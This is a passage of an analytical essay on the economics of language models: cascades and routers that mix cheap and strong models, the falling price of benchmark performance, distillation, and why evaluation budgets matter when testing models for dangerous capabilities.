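The accuracy is easier to get wrong. Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma (2026) point out in *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* that the second model receives only the tasks that the first one failed, which are harder than average. A solves 90 percent of all tasks, but it can't be assumed to solve 90 percent of B's failures, which would bring the total to 97 percent. If all of B's 72 successes are among A's 90, A solves 18 of the remaining 28, and the total is 90 percent, the same as A alone, for 38 percent of the price.

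If the check accepts half of B's errors, only 14 tasks in a hundred reach A, which solves nine of them. The cascade then scores 81 percent for 24 cents. Adding the price of an error shows when each option is best:

| Price of an error | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below $1.56 | B alone |
| $1.56 to $8.44 | B, then A if the check rejects B's answer |
| Above $8.44 | A alone |

So even a mediocre check makes the cascade the best choice over a fairly wide range of error costs, but A alone is still better when errors are expensive. Zellinger and Thomson's cascades mostly followed the same pattern.

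People can easily mistake a mediocre check for a good one. Elbakoury and colleagues give the example of a model that copies the date, account number and total from an invoice. A program can confirm that all three fields are filled in and correctly formatted, but it would accept a wrong account number in the right format. They recommend comparing the values with the original invoice where possible.

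The buyer also has to decide how doubtful B's answer must be to justify calling A. B's 10 cents are already spent, so the only added cost is A's full price of $1.00. If an error costs $5, calling A is worthwhile when it raises the chance of a correct answer by at least 20 percentage points. Some questions are not worth sending to A even when B's answer is doubtful, because A would probably fail too.

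This also helps explain why long cascades rarely do better than short ones. Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, built cascades from eight models and tested them on five benchmarks with nine ways of scoring confidence. Cascades of two models beat the best single model at the same budget by 2.1 to 8.2 points. Allowing a third, fourth or fifth model brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons, and never added more than 0.43 points. In simulations, a third model helped on most benchmarks when the confidence score reflected only whether the current model was right. It stopped helping when the score also reflected how hard the question was for every model, because the cascade then sent later models many questions they couldn't answer either.

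Using two models looks better partly because it is compared with using only one. If a budget is too small to run the strong model on every question, a single-model strategy has to use the weak one throughout and leave money unspent. Randomly assigning questions to the two models would also do better than that. *ORACLE* (2026) uses this stricter baseline to test a system that chooses between models on coding and command-line tasks. Halfway between the cheapest and most expensive settings, the system scored 6.4 points higher than a random mixture, with a confidence interval from 2.9 to 12.5.

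### Routers

A router chooses which model to use before any model answers, which avoids paying for a failed first attempt. It usually estimates each model's chance of solving the task and weighs that against the model's price. One simple kind of router finds the most similar questions in a set of past results and picks the model that did best on them.

A perfect router would send A only the 18 tasks that A can solve and B can't, and send B everything else, including the ten tasks that neither can solve. It would score 90 percent at an average cost of 26 cents per task, which is even cheaper than the cascade with a perfect check. A router that can't tell the tasks apart is no better than a random mixture. To reach 81 percent, it would have to send half the tasks to A, at an average cost of 55 cents.

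The useless router could still make accurate predictions on average. If B solves 72 percent of the tasks, a router that gave B a 72 percent chance on every task would predict the total correctly, but its predictions wouldn't help decide which tasks to send to B. Elbakoury and colleagues therefore recommend testing whether a router can separate easy tasks from hard ones, as well as whether its probabilities are right on average.

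### The Capability Frontier

In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) estimated the gain from perfectly choosing a model for each question. They ran 21 models on 16 benchmarks, ten times per question, and calculated the results of an oracle, an imaginary router that knows each model's chance of solving each question. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of that chance, and picking the highest estimate favours models that were lucky, so they corrected for this bias.

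The oracle made 54 percent fewer errors on average than the best single model on each benchmark, and cost less on average. It could also match the best model's accuracy for 85 percent less.

The 54 percent figure overstates the improvement on hard tasks. It is the average of the percentage reductions in errors on 16 benchmarks, many of which were nearly saturated. On the C++ version of HumanEval, the score rose from 95.1 to 99.3 percent, which removed 86 percent of the errors. On the much harder Terminal-Bench 2.0, it rose from 40.8 to 49.0 percent, which removed only 14 percent. The average score across all the benchmarks rose from 82.4 to 88.8.

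The 82 percent reduction in errors in the paper's title requires every model to answer each question ten times and a free, perfect judge to pick a correct answer if there is one. The abstract presents this as a comparison at matched cost, but the paper's results put the average cost at $9.34 per question, against $0.17 for the best single model. Fowler and colleagues think a more efficient search could achieve the same result for much less money.

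Like cost-of-pass, a perfect judge gives credit for lucky guesses. Choosing from one answer per model, it scored 100 percent on GPQA Diamond, where each question has four options. If 21 models guessed at random, at least one would be right 99.8 percent of the time.

### How near real routers come

Real routers fall well short of an oracle, a hypothetical router that always picks the best model for each question. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten routing methods using 33 models and 21 datasets. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) reports that, in those results for a group of 20 small models, the best single model averaged 68.0 percent, the best router 71.9 and the oracle 91.6. The best router therefore achieved about a sixth of the oracle's gain over the best single model.

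In a second group of 13 larger models, GPT-5 was the best single model. The best routers were up to 4 percent more accurate than GPT-5, or matched its accuracy at up to 31.7 percent lower cost. That saving is useful but much smaller than the oracle's 85 percent or FrugalGPT's 98 percent. Several methods, including FrugalGPT, had trouble saving money without losing accuracy. The commercial router OpenRouter was 24.7 percent less accurate than GPT-5, although it chose from a different set of models.

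Better routing methods don't seem to solve the problem. In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 21 methods on five benchmarks. The top five differed by an average of only 0.22 percentage points, and even the best configurations were 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle. Looking up similar past questions did about as well as any of the more elaborate methods. Combining ten times as much training data with larger text encoders and further training raised accuracy by 1.24 points on average.

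Lu and colleagues explain this by saying that the routers mainly learn how good each model is overall. That is enough for most questions, but the oracle gains most on those where the models that are usually best fail. On one benchmark with nine models, the 14 percent of questions that at most three models answered correctly accounted for 65 percent of the gap. The wording of a question may not reveal which model will succeed. A promising alternative is to let the router see the beginning of each model's answer, although that costs extra.

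Some of the gap may be due to chance. If two equally good models each get different questions right by chance, an oracle that chooses between them after seeing the results will look better than either, but no router could predict which one to choose. In *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026) trained five versions of the same model that differed only in their random starting conditions, and chance could account for 0.096 of an apparent gap of 0.113. Chance explains less of the gap for models from different developers. When Lu and colleagues based correctness on ten answers instead of one, about 93 percent of the gap remained.

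When models have predictable strengths, a simple table can provide much of the benefit of a router. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (Lee, 2026) tested 14 recent models on 294 questions, covering seven types of task in three languages. A fixed table assigning a model to each kind of question got 262 right for $3.33, while the best single model got 245 right for $7.69. Lee chose the table's entries using the same questions it was tested on, so it would probably do worse on new ones. The saving is more convincing than the extra correct answers, because the total cost changed by less than 4 percent when Lee repeated the whole test.

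### Switching models during long tasks

Large savings are harder with agents, partly because the few tasks that need the strong model may be the longest. Elbakoury and colleagues consider a strong model that costs 25 times as much per token as a weak one. If a router sends 2 percent of requests to the strong model and all requests are equally long, the bill is one-seventeenth of what it would be with the strong model alone. If those 2 percent use 100 times as many tokens as the rest, the router saves only about a third compared with using the strong model for everything.

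Changing models partway through a task also loses the discount for cached text. Suppose B works on a task until the record is 100,000 tokens long, and then A takes over. At $10 per million input tokens, A's first reading of the record costs $1.00. If A had done the earlier steps itself, most of that text would have been cached at a tenth of the price, and the reading would have cost little more than 10 cents. *TurnCost* (2026) notes that several studies of routing leave out this added cost. It adds that the largest reported savings, such as a 71.8 percent cut in cost with 97.3 percent of the quality, generally come from tasks of only 4 to 12 steps.

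A router for coding agents can still save money if a small model explores the code before the router chooses which model will fix the bug. The router in *Scrouting* (2026) works this way, and it matched the strongest model's success rate at $0.49 per solved task instead of $0.69, though this result comes from the data used to tune the system.

Such savings may not come entirely from the router. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a routed system that solved 159 tasks, against 158 for the best single model, at about a fifth of the cost per solved task. A version without a router, which always used the cheapest model to write the fix, did equally well as long as that model received the same verified information about the task.

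## How fast top performance becomes cheap, and why

A buyer who finds A too expensive and B too weak can also wait. If a model as good as A will cost 10 cents per attempt in a year, B's discount is less impressive, because any developer might match it just by releasing a model later. B's score may also be less impressive than it looks, since an earlier, more expensive model may have reached 72 percent first. How much credit B deserves therefore depends on how fast the price of a given level of performance falls, and why.

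Three recent studies measured the speed. Their estimates are 13-fold a year, 5- to 10-fold a year and less than 2-fold a year.

### The cheapest way to reach a score

The fastest estimated decline comes from Epoch AI. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the cost of reaching a given score has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023. At that rate, the cost after a year is 0.53⁴, or about 8 percent, of its starting value, a 13-fold fall.

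Huxiu's *当“思考”开始像电一样便宜* (2026), an article from a Chinese business outlet, explains Epoch AI's method. For each model, Epoch AI draws a curve showing how the score changes with spending per question. It then overlays the curves of many models to find the cheapest way to reach a given score on a given date. The method accounts for models that have a low price per token but use many tokens, and it includes the cheap settings of expensive models.

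The five benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) report that the price of a given level of performance falls 7- to 10-fold a year on the games and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a level, by 66 percent a quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later, they fall by 32 percent a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. One explanation they suggest is that the first company to reach a level can briefly charge a premium, until competitors and better technology bring the price down.

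Costs also fall unevenly. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) reports that costs on FrontierMath, a very difficult mathematics benchmark, changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in mid-2026. Someone who waited six months for a lower price could have saved a lot or very little, depending on when they started waiting.

In Epoch AI's best-known example, Roodman and Bye write that OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, for 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for $0.0004, a 725-fold fall in price. Roodman and Bye count from 31 January 2025, which they wrongly give as o3's release date. OpenAI released the smaller o3-mini that day and the full o3 on 16 April.

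If the 30 cents was o3's cost, the price fell 725-fold in about 15 months, or about 200-fold a year. If it was o3-mini's, the date is right but the model is misnamed, and the price fell about 90-fold a year. Both rates are far above 13-fold a year, so the example isn't typical. A single wrong date should affect an average across five benchmarks much less.

In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, the economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) repeats the January date but usefully points out that the leading developers' own models are becoming cheaper at any given level of performance. OpenAI made both models in the comparison, the expensive original and the cheap one that followed it.

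Price declines measured over short periods can be even steeper. CatalystNeuro calculated that the cost of reaching one level of the Artificial Analysis index fell from $1.22 per task in February 2026 to 2.2 cents in August, a 56-fold drop in under six months. But the company estimates that a 100-fold drop takes about a year, which is a much slower rate than the one from February to August.

### The rising cost of the best results

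Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, took prices from archived Artificial Analysis pages covering April 2024 to November 2025. They multiplied these by the number of tokens each model had used in Epoch AI's tests, which gave the cost of running a whole benchmark. Then they fitted this equation:

log(cost of running the benchmark) = b₀ + b₁ × log-odds of the score + b₂ × time

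The number b₂ measures how much the cost changes each year for models with the same score. The main analysis uses only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall, frontier models | 90% confidence interval | Yearly fall, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8-fold |
| Practice version of AIME | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0-fold |
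| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | 1.6-fold |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise these results as a 5- to 10-fold fall in price each year. The interval for SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing software bugs, is so wide that the price may not have fallen at all. Like Epoch AI, they found that prices fell fastest at the highest levels of performance. The cost of reaching the highest range of scores on GPQA Diamond fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest range.

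Over the same period, the cost of running the best model on each benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Both trends can occur at once. If a given amount of computing becomes ten times cheaper but a new record takes a hundred times as much of it, the new record costs ten times as much as the last one.

Some of the progress in scores therefore came with higher spending. On GPQA Diamond, the log-odds of success for frontier models rose by 1.30 a year, but by only 0.68 after Gundlach and colleagues adjusted for cost. A model that started at 50 percent would reach 79 percent in a year at the first rate and 66 percent at the second. About half of the measured progress on this benchmark came with higher costs. On the other two benchmarks, the adjustment reduced the trend by less than a fifth.

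This is only a correlation, and it depends on which models are in the sample. Among the seven models that set a new GPQA Diamond record, adjusting for cost did not change the trend. Seven models are too few to be conclusive, but this result weakens the claim that developers got half of their record scores simply by spending more.

When Gundlach and colleagues limited what a model could cost to run on AIME, the best model under a 10-cent limit (B's price) did about as well as the best model under a $1.00 limit (A's price) had done three months earlier.

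### The average price of capability

In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) tracked prices across the whole range of models on sale instead of only the cheapest, which is closer to how a statistics office measures prices. The study combines 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale estimated from 4,605 benchmark scores.

The simplest index of this kind follows the price of each existing model from month to month. It fell by only 7 percent a year between January 2025 and July 2026. But it misses most improvements, because a new model that is much better than an old one at the same price doesn't count as a price cut. Zhu's main index corrects for this by estimating how price depends on capability. Measured in logarithms:

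change in quality-adjusted price = change in average price − price of capability × gain in average capability

The quality-adjusted price per token fell by about 40 percent a year, with a 95 percent interval from 10 to 59 percent, entirely because models improved while prices stayed similar. The average log price rose by 0.07 a year, but the gain in capability was worth 0.58, which left a net fall of 0.51.

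Half of the index's fall came in two months, February and September 2025. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini contributed most in February, and GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini contributed most in September. The index did not fall from January to July 2026.

These figures are from the November 2026 version of the study. The first version reported a faster fall, of 0.73 a year, because it included August 2026, when the prices came from a different source. Zhu also withdrew the first version's result for the price of a completed task. In the new version, every interval for the change in that price includes zero.

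The price of completed work may still have changed. Artificial Analysis had measured each model's token use per task only once, in July or August 2026, so Zhu had to apply those counts to every earlier month. The data also cover only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier, so they can't confirm or contradict the 13-fold estimate.

### Why the estimates differ

| | Roodman and Bye | Gundlach and colleagues | Zhu |
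|---|---|---|---|
| Price measured | Cheapest way to reach a score | Running a benchmark, at a given score | A million tokens, at a given capability |
| Period | 2023 to mid-2026 | April 2024 to November 2025 | January 2025 to July 2026 |
| Yearly fall | 13-fold | 5- to 10-fold | 1.7-fold (40%) |
| Time for a tenfold fall | 11 months | 12 to 17 months | 4.5 years |

The lowest price can fall much faster than the average. If ten equally good models cost $1.00 each and one provider cuts its price to 10 cents, the lowest price falls by 90 percent, but the average on a logarithmic scale falls by only 21 percent. Zhu also tracked the lowest token price among the more capable models, which fell by 37 or 57 percent a year, depending on how capable a model had to be. That is still far short of 13-fold, so other factors must also contribute.

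The price per token can also rise while the cost of a task falls. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27 percent. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token cost about three times as much, but the total cost fell to about a third.

Tokens don't fully explain why the estimates differ. An earlier estimate from Epoch AI also measured prices per token and found that they fell 9- to 900-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues think their estimate is lower partly because they left out the earliest period, when prices may have fallen unusually fast, and partly because they included many more models. Both groups also found that prices fell much faster for levels of performance that models had only just reached.

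Zhu's most important finding concerns the benchmarks themselves. Six of the ten benchmarks that hold the capability scale together behaved differently for models released in different years, which could mean that some models had seen the answers in training. Zhu removed those six and recalculated everything. The ranking of the models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old and new rankings. But the estimated price fall changed a lot:

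| How Zhu handled errors in the capability estimates | Yearly fall with all ten benchmarks | Yearly fall without the six suspect ones |
|---|---|---|
| Main method | 40% | 29% |
| Standard correction for measurement error | 53% | 30% |
| No correction | 59% | 32% |

A ranking depends only on the order of the models, but a price index also depends on the distances between them. Without the six benchmarks, the average model improved by about as much as before, but a step up in capability went with a much smaller rise in price. With no correction for errors, the price of capability in Zhu's formula fell by about half, and so did the value of the improvement. Under the main method, the slowdown is smaller and could be due to chance.

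Leaked answers could also distort the other two studies. If a small model had learned some of the GPQA answers, the measured price of a 75 percent score would fall, but equally good work on new questions would cost as much as before.

To a buyer deciding whether to wait, the lowest price for reaching a given score matters more than the average price, because the buyer needs only one good offer. Waiting a year has therefore probably cut the price of benchmark-like tasks by a factor of 5 to 13, but the saving on other work is less certain.

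### Algorithms, hardware and competition

Gundlach and colleagues split the fall in price into three causes by comparing open-weight models with the rest. Any company can host an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of the hardware. If these models still become cheaper each year, the reason is probably technical. The rest of the fall probably comes from sellers accepting smaller margins.

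On GPQA Diamond, the price of a given score fell 4.6-fold a year among open-weight models on the frontier. Hardware costs fall by about 30 percent a year, which is a factor of 1 ÷ 0.7, or 1.43. Dividing 4.6 by 1.43 leaves 3.2 for better algorithms. Competition accounts for the difference between the 4.6-fold fall for open-weight models and the 5.3-fold fall for all models. The same steps for AIME give a much larger role to competition:

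| Cause | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Competition | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| All three multiplied, before rounding | 5.3 | 11.7 |

On both benchmarks, algorithms contributed the most. Better training lets a small model match an older, larger one, and can also teach a model to reason in fewer words. Other methods reduce the work needed for each token. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once, which is quicker than writing them one by one. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token. In November 2025, mixture-of-experts models made up much of the GPQA Diamond frontier among the more expensive open-weight models, though they were often also newer.

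The threefold figure for algorithms is less certain than the table suggests. It is what remains after accounting for hardware and competition, so it includes every other technical cause, even distillation from a rival's model. It also depends on looking only at the frontier. Among all open-weight models, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell just 1.2-fold a year, less than hardware improvements alone would produce. Gundlach and colleagues think many of those models were designed for other goals, such as speed. Energy measurements by Saad-Falcon and colleagues also suggest slower progress, with better models contributing a factor of 3.1 over two years, or about 1.8 a year.

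Hardware may also have recently contributed more than 30 percent a year. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. This suggests newer chips are better suited to running models than their arithmetic speed alone would indicate.

Developers seem to respond to competitors mainly by releasing new models at lower prices, and rarely by cutting the prices of existing ones. Existing models' prices fell by only 7 percent a year in Zhu's data, and Gundlach and colleagues found just one case of a developer changing the price of a proprietary model. It is therefore hard to tell whether a new model is cheaper because of a thinner profit margin or a better method, since both arrive with the same release.

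### How distillation makes models cheaper

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. In the technical sense, which dates from 2015, the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to each possible answer. Suppose the next word in a sentence is "dog". Ordinary text shows the student only that word. A teacher that gives "dog" a probability of 70 percent, "wolf" 29 percent and "teapot" 1 percent also shows that "wolf" was far more plausible than "teapot", so the student learns more from the same sentence.

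Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes the simpler method that is more common today. A developer sends questions to a stronger model, collects the answers and trains its own model to predict them. The developer pays for the tokens but not for the research that made the answers possible. If the new model is also smaller than the stronger one, it costs less to run.

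Developers can distil their own models as well as competitors'. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes developers using distillation to compress their own large models, merge several specialised models into one, and restore skills a model lost during later training. In the last case, the teacher is an earlier version of the same model. A cheap model distilled from its own developer's larger model is a very different achievement from one distilled from a competitor's.

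Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists three ways for a developer with less computing power to keep up: find better algorithms and data, reproduce what the leaders have invented, or train on the leaders' outputs. The last two mainly help a developer catch up, and only the first offers a chance of overtaking the leaders.

### The dispute over Chinese models

In 2026, people argued over how much the cheap Chinese models owed to distillation. According to Fudan University (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies in February of using fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. The White House addressed the issue in an April memorandum. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) quotes the memorandum's claim that models from such campaigns "do not replicate the full performance of the original", although they can look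 comparable on some benchmarks at a fraction of the cost.

If that were always true, B's 80 percent would overstate what B can do. Lebovic agrees that it was true until early 2026 but says it no longer holds consistently, and gives the cybersecurity abilities of GLM 5.1, a Chinese model, as a counterexample. Epoch AI takes a middle position in its reply to Ord, discussed below, saying that heavily distilled models are more brittle overall and tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks.

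Few people deny that distillation happens. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which found increasingly sophisticated ways of training on the outputs of American models. It is harder to tell how much worse the Chinese models would be without distillation.

Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, thinks the effect of distillation has been overstated. Beren argues that a leading model's outputs give a new model an efficient start in learning to reason, but that they are far from the main source of Chinese progress and losing them would not slow it greatly. Nathan Lambert (natolambert), in *How distillation is used today*, doubts that Chinese developers use the strongest models as teachers during reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises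 tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. He argues that models like Claude Fable would be too expensive for this and wouldn't help much. He acknowledges Anthropic's report that its models have been used this way, but doesn't think it shows a substantial effect.

Labs also distil for practical reasons that have little to do with a lack of ideas. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* mentions a team that tried buying training data from Chinese vendors and found the quality too poor to be worth the money. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the American company Thinking Machines used text from Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to begin fine-tuning its own model, Inkling. This was legal because Kimi K2.5 is open-weight, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit equivalent use of their models' outputs.

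The performance of the newest Chinese models is some evidence that they are more than copies. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) reports that Kimi K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index at its July release, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It also beat Fable 5 on 12 of 35 benchmarks, although Moonshot chose and published those results itself. With 2.8 trillion parameters, Kimi K3 is far larger than any earlier open-weight model, so Moonshot must have needed a lot of computing power as well as good data.

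The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) supports that point, reporting that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing. This forecast concerns computing power, so it doesn't show what would happen if Moonshot lost only its access to American models' outputs.

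The best test would be to train the same model twice, with and without a rival's outputs, and compare the two on new tasks. Without such a test, we can infer from the number of exchanges that a developer wanted the outputs, but not how much they improved its model. The evidence so far suggests that distillation partly explains cheap performance, and that it probably matters more for reaching a given level quickly than for exceeding it.

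### Whether high inference costs last

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, has argued that recent progress brings a lasting increase in the cost of using AI. Epoch AI set out his argument and replied to it in a February article on the inference burden.

Ord argues that reinforcement learning improves models mainly by teaching them to make good use of longer reasoning, so users get the improvement only if they pay for the extra tokens. A developer can spread the cost of training over many users, but not the cost of inference. If training costs $500 million, it adds 50 cents to the cost of each task if the model performs a billion tasks, and 5 cents if it performs ten billion. But if each task needs $1.00 of inference, that cost stays the same no matter how many tasks the model performs.

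He also argues that more reinforcement learning is a poor substitute for longer reasoning. He cites two charts that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. Using 100 times as much inference raised the model's AIME score from about 20 to 80 percent, while using 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it from about 33 to 66 percent, roughly half the gain. At that rate, a developer would need 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning (100 times 100) to match the effect of 100 times as much inference.

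Epoch AI accepts that much of the gain from reinforcement learning comes with longer reasoning, and that new abilities can be expensive at first. Its main objection is that these abilities don't stay expensive. Ord's analysis of how the cost of METR's tasks had changed included only models that were the best available at release, so it couldn't show how cheaply later models did the same work. If costs fall ten-fold a year, the fastest rate Epoch AI considers likely, a job that costs $50,000 today would cost $5,000 in a year and $500 in two.

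It also considers the 10,000-fold figure uncertain. OpenAI left the numbers off the horizontal axes of its charts, so Ord had to estimate from a few points. Better algorithms can also change the result a lot. In one study that Epoch AI cites, a newer method of reinforcement learning improved scores more than twice as fast as an older one for the same increase in computing, though the study used far less computing than OpenAI did.

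Gundlach and colleagues' results support both Ord and Epoch AI, who are describing different buyers. Running a record-setting model became 3 to 18 times as expensive each year, so costs rise for a buyer who always wants the best available model, as Ord predicts. They fall quickly for a buyer who needs only a fixed level of performance, as Epoch AI says. The first buyer's costs keep rising for as long as new records need more computing, even though each record later becomes cheap to match.

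Epoch AI also acknowledges that the fall in cost could slow down. A model may need a minimum number of parameters to work well as an agent, however good its teacher model was. If so, cheap versions of A might arrive quickly for exam questions but much later for long, unfamiliar tasks.

### What the cause implies for credit

The price trend gives a rough test of whether B is unusual. Suppose another model solved 72 percent of the tasks a year ago at $1.00 per attempt. The same performance would now cost about 8 cents at Epoch AI's average rate, or about 19 cents at the GPQA Diamond rate from Gundlach and colleagues, so B's 10 cents is about what we would expect. If the earlier model came out three months ago instead, the expected price is 53 cents at Epoch AI's average rate and 34 cents at the faster rate for new performance levels, so B is much cheaper than the trend predicts.

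A model that only keeps up with the trend can still be an achievement, because the trend consists mostly of releases like B. The prices of existing models barely fell, so if developers had released no new models after January 2025, buyers would have saved very little by waiting. But if a competitor would have released an equally good and cheap model two months after B, B's developer brought the saving forward by only two months.

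The reason for B's low price matters more when judging its developer. If B uses a new method that lets a model do the same work with less computing, the developer deserves most of the credit. The developer deserves even more if others can use the method, because it then makes their models cheaper too.

If B learned mainly from A's answers, A's developer deserves part of the credit for B's score, in addition to any it earned by reaching that level first. B's developer still deserves some credit for getting so much of A's ability into a cheaper model, provided B also does well on new tasks. If B is cheap because its provider accepts a lower profit margin, buyers save just as much, but the low price isn't evidence of technical skill. If the saving comes from better chips, much of the credit belongs to the companies that designed them.

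Outsiders can rarely separate these causes for a closed model. GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's index score at 15 percent of the cost, about two and a half months after Astra's release. A factor of about 1.3 in the saving must come from how Sol uses tokens, which is a technical improvement. The rest came from Sol's list price, which is a fifth of Astra's. That lower price could reflect a smaller model, distillation from a larger OpenAI model, better software, a lower margin or a combination of these. Outsiders can't tell how much of the price cut was an engineering achievement unless OpenAI publishes the model's size or running costs.

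## What cost means for judging dangerous capabilities

Developers and governments also test models for dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could help someone cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks. The relevant cost in these tests is what someone misusing the model would pay. Suppose the benchmark used to test A and B measured such an ability. A's score of 90 percent would show more of what is possible, but at B's price people could succeed at the tasks eight times as often for the same money.

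Many attackers also resemble the user assumed in cost-of-pass, because they can usually tell whether an attempt has worked and they lose little from a failed one unless somebody notices it. B's extra failures probably wouldn't deter a criminal, even if they might deter a hospital.

Safety evaluators need results at both high and low cost. Testing a model with a generous budget gives early warning of what it can do, and the price of the cheapest model with the same ability shows how many people can afford to use that ability.

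### How a small budget hides ability

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular gave models much larger budgets than usual on their private cybersecurity tasks. According to *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt. Models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that those tasks were too hard for the models.

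The average attempt cost about $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. Testing becomes expensive because evaluators have to run many tasks several times each.

AISI also found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. In its example, a model that solves 5 percent of tasks with 2 million tokens might solve 30 percent with 50 million. That is 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points each. If the pattern held, another 25 points would take 1.25 billion tokens, or $250 to $1,500 per attempt at AISI's prices. An evaluator who ran 100 tasks ten times each would pay at least $250,000, while someone with a single target might need only a few attempts.

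AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the best models' 80 percent time horizon on cyber tasks from about 2 hours to 14. AISI had earlier estimated that this horizon doubles every 4.7 months at the 2.5 million limit. A sevenfold rise is 2.8 doublings, so the larger budget changed the result by as much as 13 months of progress. A low limit also understates the rate of progress, because the trend over the past year was about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens.

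Low limits have this effect because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI looked at the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each of 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cyber tasks. An agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week-long one. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. One of AISI's simulated attacks on a company network, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

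More tokens don't always help. On HealthBench, a test of medical ability, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. It also notes that METR's results suggest the gains may not continue on all software tasks.

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) gives a more direct counterexample. One model ran out of tokens on about 81 percent of the tasks it failed in Cybench, a set of cybersecurity problems, but raising the token limit in simulation hardly improved its success rate. The model seems to have used its tokens without getting closer to a solution. However, the simulation appears to have applied lower limits to recorded runs, so it can't show how the model would have done with more tokens than the real limit allowed.

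Low token limits can still be useful for comparing models. AISI keeps a limit of 2.5 million tokens in one series of tests, although it knows this understates what models can do. Without the limit, recent models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon. Results from that series are a poor basis for deciding whether a model is safe, though they are reasonable for ranking two models.

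### Cottier's argument about timing

In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Ben Cottier of Epoch AI (2025) explains why this problem is urgent. Reasoning models do better the more people spend on running them, so a thorough evaluation is expensive too, perhaps millions of dollars a year. But once a model has shown a new capability, the price of that capability falls quickly. If nobody pays for the evaluation now, the first sign of the capability may come when many people can already afford it.

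Suppose a dangerous capability costs $10,000 per success today. Epoch AI's average rate of decline, 47 percent a quarter according to Stewart's *Epoch Brief* of October 2026, leaves 53 percent of the price after three months. The time until it costs $100 is then:

months = 3 × ln(10,000 ÷ 100) ÷ −ln(0.53) = 22

Other rates give quite different answers:

| Yearly fall in price | Months until $10,000 becomes $100 |
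|---|---|
| 5-fold | 34 |
| 9-fold | 25 |
| 13-fold (47 percent a quarter) | 22 |
| 900-fold | 8 |

Cottier's own range was 9- to 900-fold a year, and he was unsure whether such rapid declines would continue.

An evaluator willing to spend $10,000 per success could find the capability today, while one with a limit of $100 would find it 22 months later, when anyone with $100 could use it. At Epoch AI's average rate, each tenfold increase in an evaluator's budget gives about 11 more months of warning.

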